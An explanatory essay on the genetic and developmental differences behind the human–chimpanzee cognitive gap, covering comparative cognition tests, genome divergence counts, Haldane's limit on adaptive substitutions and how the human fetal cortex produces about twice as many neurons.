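# How many genetic and developmental changes separate human from chimpanzee cognition

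## The question and the biology needed to follow it

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived about six million years ago. Their genomes, the complete sets of DNA that each species inherits, are very similar, but only humans have grammatical language, written mathematics and science. Since then, the human line has acquired DNA changes that altered how the brain grows. The question is how many such changes there were and how much each one contributed to human cognition. On the few-changes view, a handful of genetic changes with large effects produced most of the human cognitive advance, while on the many-changes view, the advance was the sum of hundreds or thousands of changes with small effects.

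To count the genetic and developmental changes that separate human from chimpanzee cognition, one first needs a reasonable idea of how the two differ, which is harder to define than it looks.

### What the cognitive gap consists of

Adult humans learn much of what they can do from other people, through language, schooling and practice, so comparing adults of the two species mixes inherited differences with cultural ones. The best-known comparison therefore uses toddlers. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave sixteen tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in an Indonesian care centre. None had seen the tasks before. Ten tasks concerned the physical world. They included following a reward as the cups over it changed places, choosing the larger of two quantities,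 telling from a rattling sound which cup was full, and raking in food with a stick. The other six concerned other individuals, and included copying a demonstrated solution, following a person's gaze or pointing to find food, and working out what someone was trying and failing to do.

The design set two hypotheses against each other. If humans simply have more general intelligence (better memory, faster learning, sounder inference), children should lead by a similar margin everywhere. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from their group, children of this age should lead mainly on the social tasks. The scores, as percentages of correct responses, were these:

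| Scale | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind (reading others' goals and perceptions) | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |

Herrmann and colleagues interpreted this as strong support for the idea that humans have special social skills, and as no support for a general cognitive advantage. They argue that toddlers' early skill at learning what others know later produces mathematics and other advanced cognitive skills.

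Some of the pattern depends on how the scores are averaged. Each overall score is the mean of three scales, and one of the social scales, social learning, consists of a single task with three trials. Without it, the children's lead over chimpanzees on the social side falls from 38 points to about 20. The tie on causality also comes from averaging opposite results. Children beat chimpanzees on all three causality tasks that called for a judgement before acting (about 80 against 63 on average) but did far worse on the single trial with the stick (23 against 74). Herrmann and colleagues noticed the children's advantage on the judgement tasks, and allowed that humans might be specialised for understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's mental states.

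A harsher objection is that the comparison itself was confounded. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) list nine studies that set apes against children, including this one. They argue that all nine confounded species with testing environment, relevant experience, sampling and procedure, and that nearly all confounded it with age too. The children had spent their lives among people who point at things, and most of the apes had not. In an earlier study of pointing, the two human-raised apes did about as well as the children when their scores were separated from the other apes'. Two apes are a very small sample, but the result bears directly on social cognition, where Herrmann and colleagues found the large difference. They can partly answer that the children also sat behind a Plexiglas window and were shyer than the apes, so discomfort with the test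 does not obviously explain the apes' low scores. In *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, a reply to an earlier critic, Tomasello and Call maintained that experiments control for most such threats and that captive apes show no sign of being less able than wild ones. They added that human-raised apes may be more able, which if anything supports Leavens and colleagues, because the apes and children given the battery were reared differently.

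Researchers can at least match the species by age. In *Differences in the early cognitive development of children and great apes*, Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues (2014) compared 48 children aged two to four with 42 chimpanzees and bonobos in the same age range, and followed 44 young apes for three years. They still found differences in the pattern and pace of development, above all that certain social skills appeared early in humans.

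Other differences between humans and chimpanzees appear later in childhood and are not especially social. *The shifting shelf task* (Reindl, Völter and colleagues, 2023) tested the ability to switch attention between two rules. Each of two sets of shelves held four boxes, with the reward in a different box on each set, so participants had to keep track of which set was in use. The 52 chimpanzees did about as well as three- and four-year-olds and worse than five-year-olds, a difference that a study of toddlers would miss. It is also unclear whether such skills vary together as a single trait. *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* (Völter, Reindl and colleagues, 2022) gave nine tasks on memory, self-control and attention to 185 children and 55 chimpanzees. Correlations between tasks were low to moderate in both species, and the data could not show whether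 the tasks drew on one, two or three underlying abilities.

Genes therefore have to account for only part of the gap between a physicist and a chimpanzee, namely the difference in what a young brain can learn and how long it keeps improving. Human culture accounts for much of the rest.

### Brain size and neuron number

Yang (2024), in *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution*, puts the volume of the human brain at 1,250 cubic centimetres. Herrmann and colleagues put it at roughly three times that of the great apes, which implies about 400 for a chimpanzee. Both volumes are species averages, and healthy human adults differ by several hundred cubic centimetres.

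Most comparisons concentrate on the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles perception, planning and language, and on its neurons, the cells that carry signals. Yang gives 16.3 billion cortical neurons for humans and 8 billion for chimpanzees. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, also puts the human number at roughly twice that of other great apes. Researchers estimate such totals by counting cells in samples from a few brains and scaling up, and individuals can differ by billions, so it is safer to say that humans have about twice as many than to rely on a figure as precise as 16.3 billion.

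Lancaster calculates that to double the number of neurons, a fetus must produce 8 billion extra over about 112 days, or almost 3 million more every hour. She also points out that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, so it is unusual in its size.

Neuron number and intelligence go together across distant species, but a large difference in neuron number need not bring a large difference in test scores. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the battery to 13 macaques and 5 baboons. Chimpanzees beat the macaques on spatial understanding and tool use but on none of the social tasks. By Yang's figures, a macaque has only about 1.7 billion cortical neurons, under a quarter of the chimpanzee's total. The sample was small, and Schmitt and colleagues concede that tasks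 designed to pick out human skills may understate differences among other primates.

### How a cortex is built

The cortex begins as a thin wall of progenitors, dividing cells that give rise to neurons, around a fluid-filled space. At first each progenitor splits into two more, so their number doubles with every round. From about the eighth week of human pregnancy, according to Yang, the main progenitors, called apical radial glia, switch to uneven division, in which one daughter cell remains a progenitor and the other goes on to make neurons. Another round of doubling produces twice as many progenitors, while a longer period of uneven division produces more neurons from each progenitor.

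New neurons then migrate towards the outer surface of the wall by climbing along long fibres, one from each radial glial cell. Neurons that form the deep layers of the cortex arrive first, and later ones pass them and settle above. In humans, the upper layers come mostly from outer radial glia, progenitors that divide farther from the fluid, and production of upper-layer neurons continues until about week 26.

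Once in place, a neuron grows one long output fibre and many branching input fibres, and forms synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. The young brain makes more synapses than it keeps. Over childhood and adolescence it strengthens some and removes others, partly according to use, which is one way experience shapes the adult brain. A genetic change could act at any of these stages by changing the number of progenitors, how long they divide, where neurons go, or how fast connections mature.

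### DNA, genes and how a change spreads

DNA is a chain built from four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. People inherit one copy of the genome from each parent, and each copy contains about three billion letters. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can copy into a working molecule, which in most familiar cases carries the instructions for a protein. Proteins build the cell's structure, speed up its chemical reactions and pass on signals. Only one or two per cent of the human genome codes for proteins.

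Nearly every cell in the body carries the same genes, and a neuron differs from a liver cell because different genes are active in it. Gene regulation is the control of that activity. It depends partly on enhancers, stretches of DNA that make no protein but raise a gene's activity in particular cells at particular times. Enhancers matter for evolution because a change in one can raise a gene's activity in fetal brain progenitors for a few weeks without affecting the rest of the body, while a change in the gene's protein takes effect wherever the body uses that protein and would do harm in many organs.

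DNA changes when a cell copies it wrongly. One letter may replace another, a few letters may drop out, or a long block may be duplicated elsewhere in the genome, sometimes creating a new gene. Every such mutation starts in one individual. If it spreads until all, or nearly all, members of the species carry it, it is called fixed, and a fixed one-letter difference is called a substitution.

A mutation does not have to be useful to become fixed. A population of N people carries 2N copies of each stretch of DNA, and a new mutation starts as one of them. If it is neutral, meaning it has no effect on survival or reproduction, chance alone decides whether it spreads, and its probability of eventually replacing all the other copies is 1/(2N). If each copy mutates at rate μ per generation, 2Nμ new neutral mutations appear in the population every generation, and the number expected to become fixed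 is 2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ. The population size cancels, so neutral substitutions accumulate at a steady rate whatever else is happening to the species. A helpful mutation is more likely to become fixed, but most are still lost. In the standard approximation, a mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a small fraction *s* becomes fixed with probability of about 2*s*, so one with a 1 per cent advantage disappears about 98 per cent of the time.

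### Four counts that are easy to confuse

The small percentage by which the human and chimpanzee genomes differ includes all their DNA differences. Most of these are probably neutral, and about half arose on the chimpanzee side. Biologists work out on which side a difference arose by looking at a more distant relative, such as the gorilla. If the gorilla and chimpanzee share a letter where humans have a different one, the shared letter is probably ancestral, meaning the common ancestor had it, and the human letter is derived.

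Far fewer of these differences have any effect. This smaller count covers any change that alters a protein or a gene's activity in some tissue, so it includes changes to the skin, gut, immune system and skeleton.

The number of differences that affect cognition is smaller still, and the few-changes and many-changes views differ over this number. Nobody can determine it from a DNA sequence alone. The differences also need to be weighted by the size of their effects, because ten changes might each account for a tenth of the advance, or one of the ten might account for nearly all of it.

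The number of those cognitive changes is separate from their description length, which is the number of bits needed to specify them. Specifying a substitution takes about 31.5 bits to name one of three billion positions and about 1.6 bits to name one of three possible new letters. A thousand substitutions therefore take about 33,000 bits, or four kilobytes, roughly a page or two of plain text. A duplication that copies 100,000 letters takes fewer than 100 bits, because the description only has to give where the block starts, where it ends and where the copy goes. These figures cover only the changes and assume an ape genome and an ape embryo to apply them to.

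### What each view commits its holders to

On the few-changes view, putting one or a few human DNA changes into ape tissue, or reversing them in human tissue, should greatly shift some important trait. This is plausible for neuron number because progenitors multiply by doubling, so a slight delay in one switch could have a large effect. On the many-changes view, most single changes should do little, and human cognition should be polygenic, meaning influenced by very many variants of small effect. There could also be a few large changes and many small ones that adjust the brain to them.

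Current reviews leave the question open. Yang proposes that genes found only in humans may not be essential for most of the expansion of the cortex, because the signals that drive it are old and shared with other mammals. This weakens the case for new genes but doesn't settle the number of changes, since one change or a hundred could strengthen an old signal. Lancaster calls the genetic origin of the human brain's changes an open question and says the next task is to move from correlation to causation.

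Writers on AI care about the answer because, if a few changes were enough to produce human cognition, general intelligence might depend on a simple ingredient that ape brains lack and that AI developers could suddenly discover. If thousands of small changes were needed, the evolutionary record would give less reason to expect one decisive discovery.

Even a clear result from an experiment on brain tissue would not show how a change affects cognition. An experimenter can count the neurons in the tissue, but the tissue cannot copy a demonstrated solution or learn a grammar. A change with a large effect on the number of cells may therefore have a small effect on thought.

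## How much the two genomes differ, and how much of it could matter

### Where "99 per cent the same" comes from

The claim that humans and chimpanzees share 99 per cent of their DNA predates the sequencing of either genome. Suntsova and Buzdin (2020), in *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression*, trace it to early comparisons of protein-coding DNA, which left out nearly all of the genome.

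*Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005) was the first comparison of the two whole genomes. The consortium sequenced Clint, a captive-born male chimpanzee, and aligned his DNA with the human sequence, matching up corresponding letters. This worked for about 2.4 billion letters. The two species differed at 1.23 per cent of those positions, and the consortium put the total at about 35 million single-letter differences. It estimated that 14 to 22 per cent of these are variants that only some humans or some chimpanzees carry, which leaves a fixed difference between the species of 1.06 per cent or less.

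The same paper also supports a much larger figure, because besides the substitutions it found about five million places where one genome had letters that the other lacked. These insertions and deletions are a seventh as numerous as the single-letter differences, but they cover about 90 million letters, or roughly 3 per cent of each genome. Mongabay's *Chimps and Humans Very Similar at the DNA Level* (2005) therefore gave the result as 96 per cent identity. Nearly half of the insertions and deletions involve a single letter, while a small number of long ones account for most of the letters. A mobile element, which is a stretch of DNA that can copy itself to new places in the genome, may add 6,000 letters in one event, which counts as one difference or 6,000 depending on the convention used.

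The figure also depends on how much of the genome the software can align. *MUMmer4*, a paper on an alignment program, gives a divergence of 1.93 per cent over 2.78 billion letters of newer versions of both genomes. It attributes the increase to the extra sequence and to a method that probably counted more of the small insertions and deletions. *High divergence in primate-specific duplicated regions* collects published estimates that range from 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for substitutions and from 3.0 to 11.9 per cent for insertions and deletions. The substitution estimates agree fairly well because they all describe the sequence that is easy to align.

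### The sequence that does not align

Older ape genomes had gaps wherever sequencing machines could not read through long repeats. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, closed nearly all of these gaps for six species, including the chimpanzee. Between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome either failed to align with another or did not align one to one. The resulting alignment gaps affected 5 to 15 times as much sequence as single-letter differences did. Both ranges come from comparisons among several apes, not just humans and chimpanzees.

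Yoo and colleagues found an average of 327 million letters of structurally divergent sequence on each ape lineage, about a tenth of the genome. It lies mostly in centromeres (the regions that a dividing cell uses to pull its chromosomes apart), in the short arms of certain chromosomes, in caps near the chromosome ends, and in segmental duplications, which are long blocks of DNA copied to another place. The chimpanzee's caps, which humans lack, consist mainly of one repeated 32-letter sequence and take up about 4 per cent of its genome. Because most of the divergence is in regions like these, it would be a mistake to conclude that a human is only 73 to 87 per cent chimpanzee.

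The amount of such sequence probably matters little. In bonobos, the repeat arrays at the centromeres range from 15,000 to 6.7 million letters, and the short ones appear to work as well as the long ones. In most of the species, 30 to 37 per cent of segmental duplications varied between the two copies of the genome inside one animal. Near the tips of some human chromosomes, the two copies from one person fail to match the same chromosome of the reference genome. Part of the problem is technical, because a program cannot determine which repeat corresponds to which when thousands are nearly identical.

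The segmental duplications are the important exception. Human-specific ones cover about 42 million letters, and a few contain new genes that are active in the fetal brain. Yoo and colleagues argue that such duplications challenge the usual view that apes diverged mainly through subtle changes in gene regulation. So a small part of the unaligned sequence may matter a great deal, but we can't tell how much from the total length of the unaligned sequence.

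### What neutral change alone would produce

Neutral substitutions accumulate at the mutation rate, so one can calculate how many single-letter differences to expect without selection. Suppose the mutation rate is 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ per letter per generation, roughly what researchers find when they sequence parents and their children, and a generation lasts 25 years. Six million years is then 240,000 generations, in which each lineage replaces 0.3 per cent of its letters. The two genomes would therefore differ by 0.6 per cent, about half of what the consortium observed.

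Most of the other half probably dates from before the split. The human and chimpanzee copies of a given stretch of DNA descend from two copies that already existed in the ancestral population, and those two had their own common ancestor further back. In a randomly mating population of constant size N, two copies take 2N generations on average to reach a common ancestor. Yoo and colleagues put the effective size of the ancestral population at 198,000, meaning that it underwent as much random change as an idealised population of that size. The average wait would then be 396,000 generations. However, that population existed only after the gorilla's line had branched off, 10.6 to 10.9 million years ago, and the earlier one had an effective size of 132,000. Allowing for this shortens the average wait to about 314,000 generations. The expected divergence is then

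2 × 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ × (240,000 + 314,000) ≈ 1.4 per cent,

slightly more than the 1.23 per cent observed. Selection does remove some harmful mutations, which would lower the total a little, but the uncertainty in the inputs is larger than that. In 2005 the consortium allowed only one or two million years for the wait before the split, and with the same mutation rate this gives 0.7 to 0.8 per cent. The calculation is also partly circular, because researchers infer the ancestral population size from the same DNA differences. It shows that neutral change can account for the total without proving that it does.

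The locations of the differences are stronger evidence that most of them did not arise through selection for human traits. Where a C is followed by a G, the DNA is chemically unstable and mutates 10 to 12 times as often as elsewhere. The consortium found that these sites make up 2.1 per cent of the aligned letters but contain a quarter of all substitutions. The Y chromosome, which passes only through males, differs by 1.9 per cent, and the X, which spends most of its time in females, by 0.94 per cent. Mutations are more common in sperm than in eggs, so this is also what we would expect if the number of differences depended mainly on the mutation rate. Selection for human traits would not produce either pattern. The consortium concluded that most of the differences reflect random drift and a minority are functionally important.

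### Narrowing 35 million differences down

How large is that minority? Each step below has its own uncertainty, which the next step inherits.

Excluding variation within each species leaves 27 to 30 million fixed differences. About half of these, 14 to 15 million, arose on the human line, if the two lines changed at about the same rate.

Comparisons among mammals suggest that selection conserves between 5 and 10 per cent of the human genome. If the changes on the human line had fallen evenly across the genome, between 700,000 and 1.5 million of them would lie in conserved DNA. The true number must be smaller, because selection will have removed many harmful changes there. If it removed the same share as it does in proteins, about 77 per cent, the low end falls to about 170,000. This step is the least certain, because DNA can also have functions in humans that it never had in other mammals,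 and a filter based on conservation would miss these.

The number of genetic changes that alter proteins is easier to estimate. The consortium compared 13,454 genes and found that 29 per cent made identical proteins in the two species. The typical protein differed by two amino acids (the units that make up proteins), one changed on the human line and one on the chimpanzee line. At one change each, about 20,000 genes give about 20,000 changes on the human line. Some genes changed much more, so the total may be nearer 30,000.

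To find out which of these changes selection favoured, geneticists compare them with silent changes, which leave the protein the same because several three-letter codes can specify the same amino acid. Silent changes are close to neutral, so they serve as a baseline. K_A is the rate of change at sites where a change would alter the protein, and K_S is the rate at silent sites. If changes to the protein were neutral too, the ratio K_A/K_S would be 1. The consortium found an average of 0.23, which gives the figure of 77 per cent removed. A ratio above 1 suggests that selection repeatedly favoured new versions of the protein.

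Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn (2006), in *What makes us human*, explain why this test misses many useful changes. A gene may have gained one very useful change while selection kept the rest of it constant, and its overall ratio would then stay well below 1. A ratio that has risen but is still below 1 is ambiguous, because the gene may only have become less important, so that selection stopped protecting it. A second test therefore compares changes between species with variants within a species. An excess of protein-altering changes between species suggests that selection spread some of them through the whole species, because helpful variants spread quickly and spend little time as variants.

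A scan of more than 11,000 genes found signs of adaptive evolution in 304. The most over-represented functions were immune defence, sperm and egg production, programmed cell death and the senses. The scan compared humans with chimpanzees, so some of that selection may have acted on the chimpanzee line. Another study found 47 genes active in the brain with particularly strong signs of adaptive evolution. It also used the macaque as a more distant relative, which helps to separate human changes from chimpanzee ones.

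| Single-letter changes | Rough count | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| All differences between the two genomes | 35 million | Covers only sequence that aligns |
| Fixed differences | 27–30 million | Estimated share of variation within species |
| Fixed on the human line | 14–15 million | Assumes equal speed on both lines |
| In conserved DNA | 170,000–1.5 million | Size of the conserved share, and how much selection removed |
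| Altering a protein | 20,000–30,000 | Extrapolated from 13,454 genes |
| Genes with signs of selection | 304 of about 11,000 tested | Misses single useful changes and all regulatory DNA |

Larger changes can be narrowed down in a similar way. Suntsova and Buzdin describe a comparison that used ape genomes assembled without the human genome as a template. It identified 17,789 fixed insertions, deletions and other structural changes specific to humans. These affected 643 regulatory regions near 479 genes, and 46 of the deletions probably disrupt a gene.

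Estimates of the number of adaptive substitutions vary much more than the counts in the table. Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn cite an estimate, based on comparing humans with macaques, of up to one substitution every 200 years. Over six million years that would be 30,000 adaptive substitutions, as many as all the protein changes on the human line. Even if the estimate covers both lines and only half the substitutions belong to humans, it leaves little room for neutral changes in proteins. The consortium found that neutral and slightly harmful changes dominate, so the estimate is best read as an upper bound.

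### Haldane's limit

Estimating how many adaptive substitutions a population could sustain is another way to bound their number. In *The cost of natural selection*, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane (1957) pointed out that a helpful variant can replace an older one only if carriers of the older one die, or fail to reproduce, more often than they otherwise would. These extra losses are called selective deaths.

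Suppose that a helpful variant with advantage *s* has reached frequency *p* in a population of N organisms, each with a single copy of the genome. In each generation there are *s*(1 − *p*)N selective deaths, and the variant's frequency rises by about *sp*(1 − *p*). Dividing one by the other gives N/*p* deaths per unit of rise. Adding these up from the starting frequency *p*₀ to fixation gives a total cost of

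N × ln(1/*p*₀).

The total number of deaths does not depend on the advantage *s*, because stronger selection causes more deaths in each generation but for fewer generations. If the variant starts at one in 10,000, the total is about 9.2N. For organisms with two copies of the genome, like apes, it doubles to 18.4N in the simplest case, and Haldane settled on about 30N to allow for less favourable cases.

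Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, describe how Haldane estimated the maximum rate of substitution. He judged that in most species selection could account for a loss of only about 10 per cent of the population per generation over the long term. If each substitution requires 30N deaths in a population of size N, and selection can cause only 0.1N deaths per generation, then substitutions must be 300 generations apart on average. At that rate, about 800 substitutions could have occurred in the 240,000 generations since the split.

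This limit does not apply to neutral substitutions, which spread by chance and need no selective deaths. At the mutation rate used above, about 38 of them become fixed every generation, and the gap between that number and one in 300 generations helped convince biologists that most substitutions are neutral. *ReMine Strikes Back* (2008), a reply to a creationist writer on The Panda's Thumb, quotes Haldane's own summary, which is more modest than its later uses. He suggested 300 generations as the mean interval between substitutions in ordinary evolution, and noted that this fits the observed slowness of evolution.

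Even if 800 were a firm ceiling covering the whole body, hundreds of those changes could still affect cognition, so it would not favour the few-changes view. It would only rule out thousands of cognitive changes, each driven to fixation by selection.

The ceiling is not firm, however, and the 10 per cent is its weakest part. Haldane based that figure on the little evidence he had, and later writers mostly kept it. Nei and Felsenstein improved the argument by asking how many surplus offspring a population has for selection to remove. If each adult leaves *k* offspring that survive everything except selection, the minimum interval between substitutions is ln(1/*p*₀)/ln(*k*) generations. With Haldane's 10 per cent, *k* is 1.1 and the interval is 97 generations, which allows about 2,500 substitutions on the human line. If *k* were 1.5, the interval would be 23 generations, which allows more than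 10,000. These figures use the single-copy formula, and the two-copy cost would halve the numbers of substitutions.

Matheson and colleagues made the first direct measurement of how many deaths are selective, using survival data on 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, grown in eight environments. Selective deaths made up between 8.5 and 95 per cent of the total, so 10 per cent is not a universal cap. But thale cress produces far more seeds than an ape has infants, so the result is weak evidence of how many selective deaths human ancestors could sustain.

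Haldane also compared the population with an ideal individual carrying every helpful variant then spreading, but when many variants are spreading at once, nobody has them all. The population geneticist Warren Ewens instead compared the average with the fittest individual likely to exist. If substitutions with advantage *s* occur every *n* generations, the variance in fitness is about *s*/*n*, and in a population of a million the best individual is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. Setting 4.9 × √(*s*/*n*) equal to Haldane's 0.1, with *s* at 1 per cent, gives an interval of just over 20 generations, or about 10,000 substitutions since the split. Matheson and colleagues accept this correction but point out that the finite number of offspring still limits selective deaths.

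Truncation selection, in which the least fit part of the population dies, also loosens the limit. Haldane treated each variant as acting separately, so each selective death counted towards one substitution. Under truncation, those that die tend to carry many disadvantageous variants at once, so one death counts towards many substitutions. John Maynard Smith used a model in which the less fit half of the population dies to argue that Haldane's limit was no obstacle. His model also assumed that the survivors could always replace the losses, so it is unclear how much of the relaxation comes from truncation. Selection in nature rarely has such a sharp cutoff, although competition for limited food or territory comes closer to it than independent deaths do.

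The number of selective deaths needed to spread a variant also depends on its starting frequency. Haldane's one in 10,000 suits a variant that was rare until the environment changed. A variant already at 10 per cent requires a quarter as many deaths, since ln(10) is 2.3 and ln(10,000) is 9.2. An ancestral population as large as the one Yoo and colleagues infer would have held plenty of such standing variation. The biologist P. J. Darlington, who compared six hypothetical cases, listed other conditions that reduce the number of deaths, including strong selection and the spread of variants within small groups that then replace other groups. He still thought selection required so many deaths that most species are never fully adapted.

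Polygenic adaptation avoids most of these selective deaths, because a trait that depends on thousands of variants can shift a long way without any of them becoming fixed. Raising a variant from 40 to 50 per cent takes N × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22N, selective deaths, a fortieth of the number needed to take one from one in 10,000 to fixation. If selection then stops, chance will eventually fix about half of the variants at 50 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if there had been no selection. That small bias, repeated over thousands of variants, could change brain size or learning ability considerably. Each substitution would look neutral by itself, and the tests that found 304 genes would miss nearly all of them.

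## How the human cortex comes to have more neurons

Comparing genomes cannot show how many changes mattered for cognition. Another approach is to start with a trait that differs between the species and ask how much development would have to change to produce the difference. Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, and this difference suits the approach because biologists know a good deal about how a fetus makes these neurons.

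### From founder cells to neurons

The progenitors that double in number at the start are neuroepithelial cells. They expand for about a day in mice and up to two weeks in primates, according to *Neurogenesis in primates versus rodents and the value of non-human primate models*. In Yang's timetable, human neuroepithelial cells begin turning into apical radial glia around week 7 of pregnancy, shortly before uneven division starts.

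An apical radial glial cell has a long fibre that neurons climb to the outer surface and a short arm that touches the fluid-filled ventricle. When the cell divides unevenly, the daughter that leaves the apical pool is usually an intermediate progenitor, which detaches from the ventricle, moves a short way outwards and divides again. *Transcriptomes of germinal zones of human and mouse* (2012) reports that in mice, about 90 per cent of the progenitors that have left the ventricle are intermediate progenitors that divide only once. In macaques and humans, intermediate progenitors often divide into two more progenitors before producing neurons (Lewitus, Kelava and colleagues, *An Adaptive Threshold in Mammalian Neocortical Evolution*, 2014). One division at the ventricle can therefore lead to four or more neurons.

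Apical radial glia also produce the outer radial glia. By about week 16, the fibres of the apical cells that stay at the ventricle no longer reach the surface of the cortex, so late-born neurons finish migrating along the fibres of outer radial glia.

### How researchers found outer radial glia

Anatomists had known for decades that some cells in the primate cortex divide far from the ventricle, in a thick band called the outer subventricular zone, but they did not know what the cells were. Hansen, Lui and colleagues (2010), in *Neurogenic radial glia in the outer subventricular zone of human neocortex*, stained dividing progenitors in fetal tissue from terminated pregnancies. Of 304 such cells in one sample, 141 had a long fibre running towards the outer surface and none towards the ventricle. Cells of this shape made the same marker proteins as apical radial glia. The team estimated that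 they were about 40 per cent of the progenitors in the band.

Hansen and colleagues also kept slices of this tissue alive and filmed them. Shortly before dividing, the body of an outer radial glial cell jumped up its fibre, by 57 micrometres on average and usually within about an hour. The upper daughter kept the fibre and remained an outer radial glial cell, while the lower one often divided again. In 13 of the 17 divisions in which the team could identify the daughters, neither had yet started to become a neuron. An outer radial glial cell can therefore produce more progenitors before its descendants become neurons, and the jumps help explain how the band thickens.

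The band's share of all dividing progenitors rose from just over 40 per cent at week 13 to more than 75 per cent at week 17. The percentages are rough because Hansen and colleagues had only one specimen for each age, but the increase is large.

Fietz, Kelava and colleagues (2010), in *OSVZ progenitors of human and ferret neocortex are epithelial-like*, independently found the same cells in humans and ferrets. They found that the cells divide at nearly random angles, whereas Hansen and colleagues saw almost every cell divide horizontally. In either case, only one daughter cell inherits the fibre.

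Fietz and colleagues suspected that the fibre keeps the cell a progenitor. They blocked integrins, proteins through which a cell senses the material around it, in slices of ferret cortex. The number of dividing cells in the group that includes outer radial glia fell by up to 87 per cent, while the number of progenitors without fibres hardly changed.

Later studies characterised outer radial glia by the genes they use. The gene HOPX is now a standard marker of these cells, according to *The HOPX and BLBP landscape and gliogenic regions in developing human brain*. Yang's group measured gene activity in single cells from human fetuses at 22 to 26 weeks and compared outer radial glia with truncated radial glia, which stay at the ventricle and mostly go on to make glia, the brain's support cells. The BMP7 and FGF-ERK signalling pathways were more active in outer radial glia. These pathways keep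 progenitors renewing themselves and delay the switch from making neurons to making glia.

Jones, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *3D epigenome of glial cell types in developing human cortex*, separated the two kinds of radial glia by their level of HOPX. They found 7,941 stretches of DNA that were more accessible to the cell's machinery in one kind than in the other. Some of the stretches that were more accessible in outer radial glia changed unusually fast in the human line. HOPX, BMP7 and the FGF genes are all much older than humans, so outer radial glia differ from the other kind mainly in how strongly they use old genes.

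### How long neuron production lasts

Lewitus and colleagues collected the main quantities for 17 species to model how each reaches its number of cortical neurons. Asterisks mark values they estimated from the length of pregnancy or borrowed from the macaque. The last column gives the number of neurons per founder cell. Founder cells are the progenitors present when neuron production begins.

| Species | Days of neuron production | Hours per cell cycle | Founder cells (millions) | Cortical neurons (billions) | Neurons per founder |
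|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 9 | 18.5 | 0.4 | 0.014 | 34 |
| Macaque | 60 | 45 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 390 |
| Orangutan | 104* | 45* | 11.6 | 8.9 | 770 |
| Gorilla | 103* | 45* | 15.9 | 9.1 | 570 |
| Human | 112 | 45* | 31 | 16.3 | 530 |

Lewitus and colleagues did not include chimpanzees in their list. They estimated that neuron production lasts for 40 per cent of pregnancy in the apes they listed. That would give roughly 92 days for chimpanzees, whose pregnancies last about 230 days. Human pregnancies last longer, so this method would give a longer period for humans even if nothing else about their development had changed.

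The length of the cell cycle, the time between one cell division and the next, is even less certain. Yang gives 18 to 26 hours for mice and up to 44 to 63 hours for primates. *Mathematical Modeling of Cortical Neurogenesis* used the macaque value for humans because the literature had no human one. In macaques, the cycle first lengthens and then shortens again. Lancaster notes that researchers do not expect large differences among apes, but one stage does seem to differ. *Progenitor-Based Cell Biological Aspects of Neocortex Development and Evolution* reports that apical progenitors take longer to physically split in human tissue than in chimpanzee tissue grown from stem cells.

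A slower cell cycle means fewer divisions per day, so it does not by itself produce more neurons. Primate progenitors divide more times only because neuron production lasts much longer. A mouse progenitor with an 18.5-hour cycle can divide about 12 times in 9 days, and a human progenitor with a 45-hour cycle can divide about 60 times in 112 days.

Much of this timing is built into the cells. Mouse progenitors in a dish make their first neurons after about 7 days, and human ones after two to four weeks, according to *Length of the Neurogenic Period*. *2D and 3D Stem Cell Models of Primate Cortical Development* reports that human and macaque progenitors each kept their own schedule when exposed to the other species' culture environment. Human progenitors also multiplied and made neurons for much longer than macaque ones. Any genetic change behind these timing differences probably acts inside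 the progenitors, rather than through the womb or the mother's hormones.

### What one more doubling does

Suppose that F progenitors double *d* times before they start dividing unevenly, and that each of the resulting cells then yields *a* neurons. The total is

F × 2ᵈ × *a*.

One more round of doubling produces twice as many neurons, whatever the other values are, so an ape that made 8 billion cortical neurons would make 16 billion instead. At 45 hours per cycle, the extra round takes about two days, less than 1 per cent of a human pregnancy.

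Prolonging uneven division increases the number of neurons much less, because uneven division adds them at a steady rate. Lengthening it from the chimpanzee's estimated 92 days to the human 112 would raise the total by about 22 per cent. A chimpanzee would need 184 days of uneven division to double its neurons.

The doubling does not require a delay either. If 90 per cent of progenitors in each round divide into two progenitors and the rest leave only one, the number grows by a factor of 1.9 per round. If the share rises to 97 per cent, the factor becomes 1.97, and after 20 rounds there are about twice as many progenitors as there would have been at 90 per cent.

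The table fits an early doubling fairly well, since humans have almost twice as many founder cells as gorillas and about the same number of neurons per founder. However, nobody has counted founder cells in gorilla embryos, so this agreement depends on estimates. *Mathematical Modeling of Cortical Neurogenesis* argues that the founder population does not necessarily scale with the number of neurons.

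Adult anatomy is better evidence. Lancaster points out that humans and other great apes have the same cortical layers, with the same proportions of cell types. She infers that evolution increased the number of cortical columns, the repeating units that run through all the layers, without changing each column's make-up. More founder cells would have that effect, whereas a longer period of uneven division should mostly thicken the upper layers, which form last.

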